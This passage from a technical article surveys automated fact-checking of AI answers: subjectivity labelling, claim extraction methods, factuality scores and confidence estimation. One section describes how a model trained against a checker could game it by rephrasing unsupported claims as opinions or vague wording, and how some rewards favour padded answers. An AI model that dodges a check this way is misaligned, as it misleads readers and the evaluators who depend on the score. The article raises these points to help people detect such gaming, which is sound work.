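With GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, the method labelled 86% of the sentences correctly, while two human experts averaged 93%. On the sentences where the votes were unanimous, about half of the total, GPT-4 scored 98% and the experts 95%. On the rest, GPT-4 scored 75% and the experts 91%. Repeating the simplest prompt eleven times was much less informative, because only about 84% of the unanimous answers were right. All these comparisons favoured the experts, who wrote the answer key themselves by discussing the sentences on which they had disagreed.

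The fine-tuned classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model that is far cheaper to run than GPT-4. When Ni and colleagues trained it on human-checked sentences and sentences on which GPT-4's votes were unanimous, it did better than GPT-4 with all three prompts. It did much worse when they trained it only on sentences where the votes had split, using GPT-4's majority label.

### Results in eight languages

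The main public contest in subjectivity detection is part of CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking competition. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity in News* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results. Teams classified sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. The organisers supplied no training sentences for four of the test languages, so the systems had to apply what they had learned from other languages.

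The contest scores entries by *macro F1*, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Precision* is the share of sentences given the class's label that belong to the class, and *recall* is the share of sentences in the class that are given its label.

| Language | Training sentences supplied | Best macro F1 | Agreement between annotators |
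|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Italian | Yes | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| English | Yes | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | Yes | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Romanian | No | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Polish | No | 0.69 | Single annotator |
| Ukrainian | No | 0.64 | Single annotator |
| Greek | No | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The best scores average 0.79 in the languages with training sentences and 0.66 in those without. In Greek, the winning system scored only 0.06 more than a program that labelled every sentence "objective" would. Such a program would score about 0.45, because 236 of the 284 Greek test sentences are objective.

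Most teams fine-tuned small models, and some also prompted large ones. *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes one such entry, which came first in Italian and tenth in English. The Arabic winner combined small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones. The competition has since moved on to other parts of fact-checking, such as writing the finished article (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026).

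### When the annotators disagree

The last column of the table may matter more than the scores. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of sentences on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If both call half the sentences opinion, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. The table mixes kappa with similar statistics, but on all of them 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

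The two experts in the AFaCTA study had an agreement score of 0.69 on the speeches and 0.58 on tweets about COVID-19. Judging by their accuracy against the final key, they disagreed on about one speech sentence in seven. Practice doesn't necessarily improve agreement. The same three native speakers labelled the German test sentences in 2024 and 2025, and their agreement fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

Disagreement like this harms training because similar sentences get opposite labels. The classifier can then learn only the annotators' average habits, or the quirks of whoever labelled the most sentences.

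Ambiguous labels also limit the score a classifier can reach. If one test label in seven could have gone either way, an ideal classifier would miss about half of those and score 93%. A system that scored higher would probably be matching the annotators' habits, so today's much stronger language models have little room to show improvement on such a test. Small gaps between systems are even less meaningful, such as the one-point gap between the top two English entries on 300 sentences.

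Romanian seems to contradict this, because it has the lowest annotator agreement but one of the highest system scores. The organisers sampled 300 Romanian sentences, but the test set contains 206. If they dropped the sentences the two annotators disagreed on, the systems were tested only on the easy ones.

### How ordinary readers do

For Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), 5,035 American adults classified five factual statements and five opinions. Pew told them to call a statement factual "whether you think it is accurate or not". All five factual statements were true, and Pew's researchers had chosen clear cases, but only 26% of respondents classified all five correctly, and 28% got no more than two right. On average, respondents classified 69% of the ten statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

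Politics influenced the answers. Among Democrats, 89% recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, compared with 63% of Republicans. More Democrats than Republicans (37% compared with 17%) also classed the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy as factual.

A 2019 survey repeated the ten statements and added two. *Fact-opinion differentiation*, which analyses the survey, reports that 46% of respondents did no better than chance. One of the added statements, "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old", was false, and only 26% called it a statement of fact. The analysis suggests that many people thought something like "that's wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion". This fits the Pew Research Center data, in which people who mistook a factual statement for an opinion mostly disagreed with it.

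Annotators who label false claims as "opinion" to be polite would ruin a fact-checking dataset, because checkers most need to find the false claims. Anyone who hires members of the public as annotators must therefore screen and train them. The crowd workers who annotated the Arabic CheckThat! data took qualification tests first.

### Sentences that fit neither class

The Pew test set aside two statements as borderline. AI answers contain many such sentences, and a checker needs a rule for each kind.

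If an answer says "The failed toll policy cut traffic on the Harwick Bridge by 2%", a subjectivity classifier is likely to mark the whole sentence as opinion because of the word "failed", leaving the 2% figure unchecked. The risk is greater if the classifier also receives a score for emotional tone, as the one in *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) does. A better rule is to split the sentence, check the figure, and treat "failed" as verifiable only if the policy had a stated target.

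Claims that depend on contested definitions are harder to spot because they sound factual. Pew classed "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections" as borderline. Evidence can establish how much fraud there was, but people disagree about how much would "undermine" a result. Pew counted "ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory" as factual. *Fact-opinion differentiation* argues that it should have been borderline too, even though ISIS had lost 95% of its territory. A prompted model will probably accept both statements as factual claims, since GPT-4 wrongly accepted statements in the AFaCTA tests by focusing on small or implied facts. The checker should look for a definition in the answer and test the claim against it. If there is none, it can check the underlying quantity without judging the loaded word.

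AFaCTA's second prompt lists specific pledges and predictions as a kind of fact, so a model that follows it will send "The bridge will close in 2040" to a verifier, even though no source can yet confirm or refute it. A separate class for predictions, like the one in the labelling scheme developed with Full Fact, would prevent that.

Hedges can make factual claims look like opinions. One earlier dataset excluded all opinions. Read strictly, that rule treats "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" as a claim and "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" as an opinion. Ni and colleagues object that a false claim can do harm with or without "I believe". The simplest remedy is to delete "I believe" before classifying the sentence. Words such as "may" and "probably" should stay, because they change what the sentence asserts.

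Official labels for reported opinions conflict. In the Ukrainian CheckThat! data, a sentence saying that a vice-chancellor believes European regulation isn't coping is labelled "subjective", while one quoting Donald Trump as saying that Europe has a big problem with immigration is labelled "objective". A classifier trained on such examples may simply learn to look for quotation marks. "Critics say the bridge is unsafe" contains one claim about the critics and another about the bridge, and a checker should test both. If the answer names no critics, the checker should ask for a source. The verb also matters. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 language models, found that both people and models are biased towards inferring a false belief from the wording "John thinks". Changing "inspectors found" to "inspectors think" could therefore cast doubt on a finding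 without altering any fact.

Causal claims are usually treated as verifiable, and AFaCTA's prompt lists them among the facts. "The new toll reduced accidents" is verifiable, but accident figures from before and after the toll aren't enough to confirm or refute it, because traffic or the weather may have changed at the same time. The checker should require evidence that compares the bridge with similar ones that had no toll, and should accept "disputed" as a result. Pew's minimum-wage statement also contains a causal claim, expressed by the words "essential" and "health".

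A metaphor has to be put into literal terms before it can be classed as a factual claim or an opinion. The English CheckThat! dataset labels "But the state's budget is nothing like a credit card" as subjective, which is fair because the sentence doesn't say how the two differ. But when a governor promised to fully fund "our rainy-day accounts", the AFaCTA experts leaned towards calling the promise verifiable, because the context showed that he meant emergency reserves. A classifier that sees only the sentence could easily miss that. If a literal paraphrase yields a definite claim, the checker should test the paraphrase; otherwise, it should treat the metaphor as opinion.

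No sentence classifier can catch true facts that mislead in combination. For example, an answer might say that a new mayor cut the road safety budget in 2021 and that deaths on the bridge doubled in 2022. Both statements could be true even if the cut affected only school crossings and deaths rose from one to two. The classifier would mark both as verifiable, and the verifier would pass both. A checker would have to write out the conclusion a reader is likely to draw, that the mayor's cut caused more deaths, and test it as a separate claim. This means guessing what readers will infer, so a person should review the result when the implied accusation is serious.

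### Belief, knowledge and fact

"I believe the bridge opened in 1934" makes one claim about the bridge and another about the speaker. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a test of whether language models keep these apart. It is built from 1,000 statements, half true and half false. In one task the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Other tasks are about whether X is true or about a third person's belief.

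A later version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards judged about 91% of both the true and the false statements correctly. Yet they were on average 34% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, and tended to correct the user instead. For beliefs attributed to someone else ("Mary believes that…"), the drop was only 1.6%. The models could evidently acknowledge that a person holds a false belief, but failed to do so consistently when that person was the user.

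In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for the cause by giving the same task, in 18 phrasings, to ten newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false statements than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt" it reversed, and accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements.

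The models' written reasoning suggested an explanation. In about 43% of a sample, the model checked whether X was true without being asked. On false statements, answers that followed such a check were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Some prompts might invite both checking and errors, so Nguyen and Salim tested whether the checking caused the errors by adding an instruction that forbade it. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81%. An instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37%.

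The models could therefore do the task but were answering a different question. The study tested no closed models, so the result may not hold for the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A checking system should ask separately whether the user holds the belief and whether the belief is true. For example, a medical assistant might need to record that a patient believes a vaccine made her ill, and "correcting" the notes would lose that information.

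### Opinion as a way around the check

If a checker skips opinions, a model can avoid scrutiny by phrasing its claims as opinions. Xu and colleagues instruct the model that extracts claims to leave out subjective or ambiguous content, which makes sense for finding errors in ordinary answers. But suppose the evidence supports seven of an answer's ten factual claims, for a score of 70%. The model can raise the score to 100% by rewriting the other three as impressions, because the checker then counts only the seven supported claims. A reader who sees "To me, Holt will always be the engineer who built the first bridge of this kind" still comes away believing that Holt's bridge was the first.

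A developer who trains a model to raise its score on such a checker rewards this rewording, even without intending to. Vague wording would work too, because some extraction methods produce a claim only when confidence in the right reading is high. One example is Claimify, from Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. The danger is an inference from how these pipelines work, since none of the experiments above trained a model against one.

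AFaCTA counts a verifiable fact inside an opinion as a factual claim, which closes part of the gap. A checker can also test the facts an opinion rests on, as the Munich court did with the alleged link between the publishers and other firms. Developers should publish both the score and the share of sentences the checker skipped. If that share rises from 10% to 40% after training while the score improves, the model may have learned to avoid the check. Some increase would be legitimate if the model used to state matters of taste as fact, so someone would have to read a sample of the skipped sentences to tell the difference.

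## Breaking an answer into checkable claims

Even after opinions are set aside, a sentence can be awkward to check because it may be right about one thing and wrong about another. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. Marking such a sentence false ignores the parts that are right. The label "partly supported" doesn't tell the reader which part is wrong, and annotators often disagree about when to use it.

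Programs also miss errors when they judge a text as a whole. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) tested a small verifier on summaries of news articles. It caught only 52% of the summaries that contained hallucinations when it judged each summary as a whole, and at least 96% when it checked them claim by claim. Splitting the summaries into claims explains only part of the improvement, because the researchers also cut the articles into passages for the second test. Checking claim by claim also produced more false alarms. Of the summaries the verifier flagged, 58% to 64% contained a hallucination, compared with 83% when it judged whole summaries.

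### From FActScore to Claimify

*Claim extraction* turns an answer into a list of claims. Four well-known methods each fix a fault in an earlier one.

FActScore splits every sentence of an answer into "atomic facts". A language model lists the facts in one sentence at a time, a checker compares each fact with Wikipedia, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports. In 2023 ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies. The model receives each sentence without the surrounding text, so it leaves pronouns as they are. For example, one extracted claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty reads "His notable film credits include The Game." This does little harm in FActScore, which checks every claim about Flaherty against his own Wikipedia page, but a web search for that sentence would not reveal who "his" refers to.

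SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims with Google, so each claim must make sense on its own. It extracts claims with nearly the same prompt as FActScore. A model then rewrites each claim using the whole answer as context, replacing vague references with names, a step called *decontextualisation*. SAFE then discards claims unrelated to the question. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) ran SAFE's extraction on five texts. The relevance filter removed 11% of the 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

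VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims. It splits each sentence and filters the claims in a single prompt, which contains the question, the sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after. The output is either a list of claims or "No verifiable claim". For an answer that explains to a child why beetroot is red, SAFE's list includes "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", and VeriScore's does not. Each VeriScore claim should describe a single event or state, with any details of time or place needed to identify it, rather than the smallest possible piece of information.

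Claimify, by Metropolitansky and Larson, can also decline to split a sentence. After dividing the answer into sentences, it handles each one in three stages:

1. **Selection.** A model drops the sentence if nothing in it is verifiable, or rewrites it to keep only the verifiable part. "Mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second" becomes "speeds up to 600 rotations per second".
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for wording with more than one meaning and asks whether readers would agree on one of them, given the context. If they would, it rewrites the sentence accordingly. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.
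3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into self-contained claims and puts any wording it has inferred from the context in square brackets.

The model runs each of the first two stages three times, and a sentence moves on only if it passes at least two of the three runs.

The third sentence of the Harwick answer was "Its engineer, Anna Holt, described the design in a 1934 article in The Structural Review." Based on their instructions, the four methods would split it roughly like this.

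| Method | Likely claims |
|---|---|
| FActScore | Its engineer was Anna Holt. Anna Holt described the design. The description was in an article. The article was from 1934. The article was in The Structural Review. |
| SAFE | The same five, with "its", "the design" and "the article" spelled out |
| VeriScore | Anna Holt was the engineer of the Harwick Bridge. Anna Holt described the design of the Harwick Bridge in a 1934 article in The Structural Review. |
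| Claimify | Anna Holt was the engineer of the Harwick Bridge. Anna Holt published an article in The Structural Review in 1934. That article [by Anna Holt] described the design of the Harwick Bridge. |

### Lost, distorted and stripped claims

Suppose Holt was the bridge's engineer but the model invented her article. Careless claim extraction could lead a checker to miss the fabrication or report a different error.

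| Fault | What the extractor returns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Lost claim | Only "Anna Holt was the engineer of the Harwick Bridge" | Nobody checks the invented article |
| Distorted claim | "Anna Holt designed the Harwick Bridge in 1934" | The verifier rejects a claim that the answer never made, since the bridge opened in 1932 |
| Missing context | "Anna Holt published an article in 1934" | An article by a different Anna Holt confirms it |

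*Claimify*, Microsoft's blog post about the method, gives examples of extraction errors. A simple prompt was used to extract 30 claims from GPT-4o's overview of problems in emerging markets. The overview said that Argentina's inflation was "causing severe economic hardship", but none of the claims mentioned hardship. It also said that the UN had found that contaminated water made residents of Derna, in Libya, ill. The extracted claim was "The U.N. found contaminated water in Derna, Libya", although the UN's finding was that the water had caused the illness.

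Removing context from a claim can reverse the verdict on it. In the post's example, the original sentence states that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. If an extractor shortens this to "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers", a checker will find plenty of evidence that the organisation works to reduce barriers and will probably mark the claim false.

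Claimify also makes mistakes. It did not split the sentence about Derna, which ended with "highlighting the need for improved water management", because readers could not tell whether that was the UN's view or the writer's. That was reasonable, but it meant that nobody would check the UN's finding, which was clear. Claimify also extracted six specific claims from a sentence that said only that Afghanistan and Sudan had faced "similar challenges" to Libya's. One was that Afghanistan had experienced challenges related to contaminated water. The answer may not have meant that, so if the claim is false, the error could be Claimify's.

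### How well the extractors work

Song and colleagues had three annotators compare the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts. The texts came from eight collections, 15 from each, and included Wikipedia articles, history answers, personal anecdotes and short stories. For each text, the annotators chose the list that better covered the verifiable content and included less unverifiable content. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and in 19 of those the preference was slight. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts.

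The annotators clearly preferred VeriScore, but the question they were asked favoured it, because SAFE was never instructed to leave anything out. SAFE extracted claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" from the anecdotes. The annotators also preferred VeriScore on biographies, where almost every sentence is factual. But they compared whole lists, and nobody counted how many verifiable claims each list missed.

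Metropolitansky and Larson did count them. They used BingCheck, a set of 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and ran every method on GPT-4o. Three annotators labelled the 6,490 sentences according to whether they contained a factual claim. The tests covered three qualities:

- **Entailment.** If the source sentence is true in its context, the claim must be true. GPT-4o judged this, and its verdicts differed from the researchers' on 5 of 80 claims.
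- **Coverage.** The claims should include everything verifiable and nothing else. GPT-4o broke each sentence into "elements", labelled each as verifiable or not, and looked for it among the claims. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good list includes both numbers and omits "iconic".
- **Decontextualisation.** A claim shouldn't lose any context that matters to the verdict.

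Metropolitansky and Larson argue that the last quality should be tested by whether missing context affects the fact-check, rather than by asking people whether the claim makes sense by itself, as earlier researchers did. "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense by itself, but if he was talking only about electric vehicles, a checker might find him opposing regulation elsewhere and call the claim false. "The court" that halted the Florida recount in 2000 is unnamed, but only one court fits. They had GPT-4o write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. A claim failed if the verdicts differed, or if the evidence for the short version did not support the full one.

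| Method | Claims extracted | Entailed by the source | Precision on elements | Recall on elements | Kept the context that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 96.7% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 81.7% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 81.2% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

DnD is another method that splits sentences and adds context in one prompt. Precision here is the share of included elements that were verifiable, and recall is the share of verifiable elements that the method included. The last column uses evidence from Google.

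VeriScore's recall is the most worrying figure in the table. It missed 44% of the verifiable elements, so the verifier had no chance to find errors in them. Annotators in the VeriScore study liked its short, clean lists, but a list can also be short because the extractor skipped claims. SAFE and DnD extracted too many claims, drawing them from nearly every sentence, including advice and opinion, because neither has instructions for sentences without facts.

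Claimify has the best balance, but its lead in keeping context is only about two percentage points, and its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant when Bing was the search engine. Claimify still failed the context test on 19% of its claims. The missing context changed the verdict for about 12% of claims, and for another 8% the evidence supported the short claim but not the full one.

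These are the developers' own results on one dataset, and they used GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to judge them. The coverage test left out every sentence that Claimify had rejected as ambiguous. The figures for elements cover only the 81% of remaining sentences on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed about whether there was anything to verify. These figures therefore describe the clearer sentences, and the methods may do worse on the others.

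Results on other texts vary. *TriQua* (2026) compares VeriScore with its own method and an older one, RefChecker, on biographies and other factual answers. It found that VeriScore's claims were the most likely to make sense alone, but that fewer of them followed from the source than of the other methods' claims, because VeriScore sometimes added information that was not in the source. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated its source, and 13 needed more context to make sense. Those answers were biographies and similar factual texts, which are easier to split than BingCheck's mix of facts and advice.

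### How splitting changes the score

The same answer can get different scores from different extractors. Suppose Holt did write for The Structural Review in 1934, but about another bridge. Two of the three claims in the Claimify version are then true, for a score of 67%. A finer extractor might add "Anna Holt was an engineer", "The Harwick Bridge had an engineer" and "Anna Holt published an article". That makes five of six claims true and raises the score to 83%.

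Song and colleagues found this kind of padding in SAFE's output. From a single description of Longwood House, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is among the best such museums, and that it is among the best in the world. Fine splitting can also count one error several times. Four of the five FActScore-style claims are about the article, so if it never existed, that single fabrication counts as four errors.

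On the BingCheck answers, the extraction methods averaged between 2.9 and 4.6 claims per sentence, excluding sentences from which they extracted none. A contract that requires "95% of claims supported" therefore means little unless it also specifies the extraction method.

Instead of averaging across claims, which dilutes errors, Oukelmoun and colleagues flag an entire answer if the evidence against any one claim outweighs the evidence for it. But each additional claim adds another chance of a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a correct answer of 50 claims 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Oukelmoun and colleagues extract at most ten claims from an answer, which limits false alarms but leaves the rest of a long answer unchecked.

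Nobody has established how small a claim should be. Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting has no natural end, since "California implemented a plastic bag ban" could be split further until it yields "California exists". They left claim size out of their evaluation, partly because earlier studies had found that smaller claims don't consistently make fact-checking more accurate. Some statements also lose meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

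Splitting an answer into smaller claims also adds work, because each claim needs its own search and verdict. *ElementCheck* (2026) keeps sentences whole for this reason. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treats the best split as dependent on the verifier, so an extractor that works well with one verifier may work badly with another.

### When the extractor corrects the answer

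An extractor is usually a language model, so it may use facts learned in training to correct an error while extracting a claim. This is *silent correction*. For example, if an answer says that the Second World War ended in 1954, the extractor may write "The Second World War ended in 1945". The verifier then confirms the corrected claim, and the answer passes despite its error. An extractor that has learned more facts could be more prone to this.

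Oukelmoun and colleagues try to prevent the extractor from correcting errors by telling it to copy each claim exactly as written, "even if it appears implausible, incorrect, or contradictory", and to use no outside knowledge. They did not measure how often an extractor corrects errors without this instruction. Only one of the 410 claims in the study above was misstated, which suggests that such corrections are rare in straightforward factual text. But that rate is an average over all claims, and an extractor can correct only the false ones, so it is weak evidence of how often false claims are corrected.

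Copying word for word conflicts with decontextualisation. An extractor that isn't allowed to rephrase "Its engineer, Anna Holt" can't replace "Its" with the name of the bridge. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that pronouns separated from the names they refer to are their system's main bottleneck, because they cause the verifier to flag contradictions that don't exist.

An extractor that is allowed to rephrase an answer can add information that wasn't in it. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a claim attributed the Curiosity rover to NASA, which is true but was not in the answer. Claimify's square brackets are a useful compromise because they show a reviewer which words the extractor added. A developer could also search the original answer for every name, date and number in the extracted claims, which would catch a claim that says "1945" when the answer said "1954".

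### Precision and recall over claims

FActScore measures *precision*, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. It excludes prompts the model declines to answer, so a model can score well by writing one safe sentence and refusing everything difficult. In tests by Min and colleagues, Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on the same base, had similar precision, but at 13 billion parameters Vicuna gave about 51 facts per biography and Alpaca gave 17. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of facts and the share of refusals with every score.

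*Recall* over claims measures how much of what an answer should contain is actually there. VeriScore combines the two in a formula that it takes from SAFE. Let *T* be the number of claims extracted from an answer, *S* the number that the evidence supports and *K* the number of supported claims that a full answer needs:

precision *P* = *S* / *T*

recall *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

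F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

A model's VeriScore is its average F1@K over the prompts in a subject area. For each area, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims per answer across all the tested models. *K* ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers.

With *K* = 20, a short answer with five claims, all supported, has 100% precision but 25% recall, so its F1@K is 40%. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 89% despite its five errors. This ranking may suit a reader who wants an overview, but not one who will act on every sentence. *HalluLens* (2025) cites a real case from an earlier generation of models. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0%.

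Recall of this kind is crude, because it counts claims regardless of whether the reader needed them. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England whose facts are correct but which omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. If *K* were 20, twenty true facts about her childhood would be enough for full recall. *K* also rises if all the tested models become wordier, because it comes from those models.

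Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure recall against sources. They retrieve documents on the question, extract the facts in them, and have a model rate each fact's relevance to the question and importance to the topic, each from 1 to 5. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, and a weighted version counts important facts more. GPT-4o mini covered 43% of the facts on LongFact but only 9% on biographies.

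They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their figures support this for biographies, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The percentages are low partly because the method counts a true claim as unsupported if the retrieved documents don't mention it. GPT-4o mini's precision on biographies, for example, was just 13%.

Both kinds of score become less reliable when developers train models to raise them. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained models with five published methods for improving factuality. One method includes the reward *S* / (1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. This resembles precision but increases with length. At 80% precision, an answer with five claims scores 0.67 and one with 20 claims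 scores 0.76. The reward also counts supported claims that are irrelevant, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained irrelevant ones. A model trained with a different method, designed for short questions, gave one-word answers even when prompted for long ones.

When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims before scoring, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. SAFE's relevance step was meant to remove such claims, but most of the claims it deleted were relevant, so Song and colleagues had good reason to distrust it. VeriScore has no equivalent step. Anyone who adds a new filter should have people read a sample of what it deletes, because it could raise a score by removing false claims.

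## Estimating confidence from the model itself

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and searching for evidence on each one takes time and money. A checker can use the model that wrote the answer to identify which claims most need a search, without consulting a source at this stage. If the model invented Anna Holt's article, for example, signs of guessing may appear in the probabilities it computed, in its answers when asked the same question again, or in its internal state.

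### Token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every token before writing it, so using these probabilities to estimate confidence takes almost no extra computation. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris". After "The Harwick Bridge opened in", a model that has learned only the general pattern might give 12% to "1932", 11% to "1931" and 10% to "1934". It writes "1932" as fluently as "Paris", but a checker with access to the probabilities can flag the year.

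The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Developers therefore often average the tokens' log probabilities instead. But averaging can hide a fabrication, because most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict. Once a model citing an article has written "The Structural", the word "Review" may be nearly certain, even if the article doesn't exist.

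Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that is certain a bridge opened in 1932 can look unsure because it splits probability among "1932", "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge dates from 1932".

Later training can make a model's confidence estimates less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier theoretical paper, described a trade-off in which later training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

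### Asking the model how sure it is

A checker can ask the model how confident it is in its answer, as a percentage. This works with any chatbot. The checker can also show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of "yes". This second method requires access to token probabilities, but it avoids the problem of probability being split among different wordings of the same answer.

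A model generates a stated percentage the same way it generates the rest of its answer, and the percentage may not match the model's real chance of being right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai after being told to answer only if it knew. Developers have to compare stated percentages with how often the answers are correct before relying on them.

### Asking the same question again

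SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, looks for disagreement between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. After the original answer, the model responds several more times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the answers to differ. SelfCheckGPT then compares each sentence of the original with each new answer. In one version, a language model judges whether the new answer supports the sentence. A sentence is more suspect when more of the new answers fail to support it.

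Suppose five new answers about the Harwick Bridge all name Anna Holt as its engineer, but only one mentions an article in The Structural Review. Two others say she described the design in a lecture, and two mention no publication. All five answers agree that she was the engineer, but four don't support the claim about the article.

All this repetition is expensive. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, propose a cheaper method called ConFactCheck, which asks about individual details:

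1. A program marks the key facts in each sentence, such as names and numbers.
2. A small model writes a question for each key fact.
3. A language model answers the questions, with little randomness.
4. GPT-4.1 mini judges whether each new answer matches the original fact.
5. If it matches, a statistical test checks whether the five most probable tokens had similar probabilities. If they did, the method flags the fact anyway, because the model may have matched it by luck.

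In the paper's example, the original sentence lists 1978, 1986 and 2006 as the years Argentina won the World Cup. When asked for the years, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the method flags the years but not the country or the tournament.

### Semantic entropy

Counting disagreements requires deciding when two answers differ. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, so "1932" and "It opened in 1932" count as one answer to the question about the bridge. The method then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

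SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each group can be used in place of p(c). With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose we ask a model ten times what year the bridge opened. Four of its answers give 1932, three give 1934, two give 1928 and one gives 1936.

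SE = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits

If all ten answers meant 1932, the semantic entropy would be zero, even if the model phrased each one differently. Entropy computed over the wording would then be 3.32 bits, which would make the model look uncertain even though its answers agreed.

A high value doesn't always indicate an error. "Name a bridge built in the 1930s" has many right answers, so a well-informed model could give a different one each time.

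### Reading the model's internal state

While it processes text, a model represents each token as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads them. A developer runs the model on many statements already labelled true or false, records the activations **h**, and fits weights **w** and a constant b so that

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the probe needs only one multiplication and addition per activation, and the model doesn't have to answer again.

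Probes require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use them on open-weight models but not on Claude or ChatGPT. They also depend on their training examples. A probe trained on statements about cities may have learned a feature of those sentences unrelated to truth, and therefore fail on legal citations.

INSIDE, a related method from 2024, needs no labels. It samples several answers, takes the model's internal representation of each and measures how much these representations vary.

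### How well the detectors work

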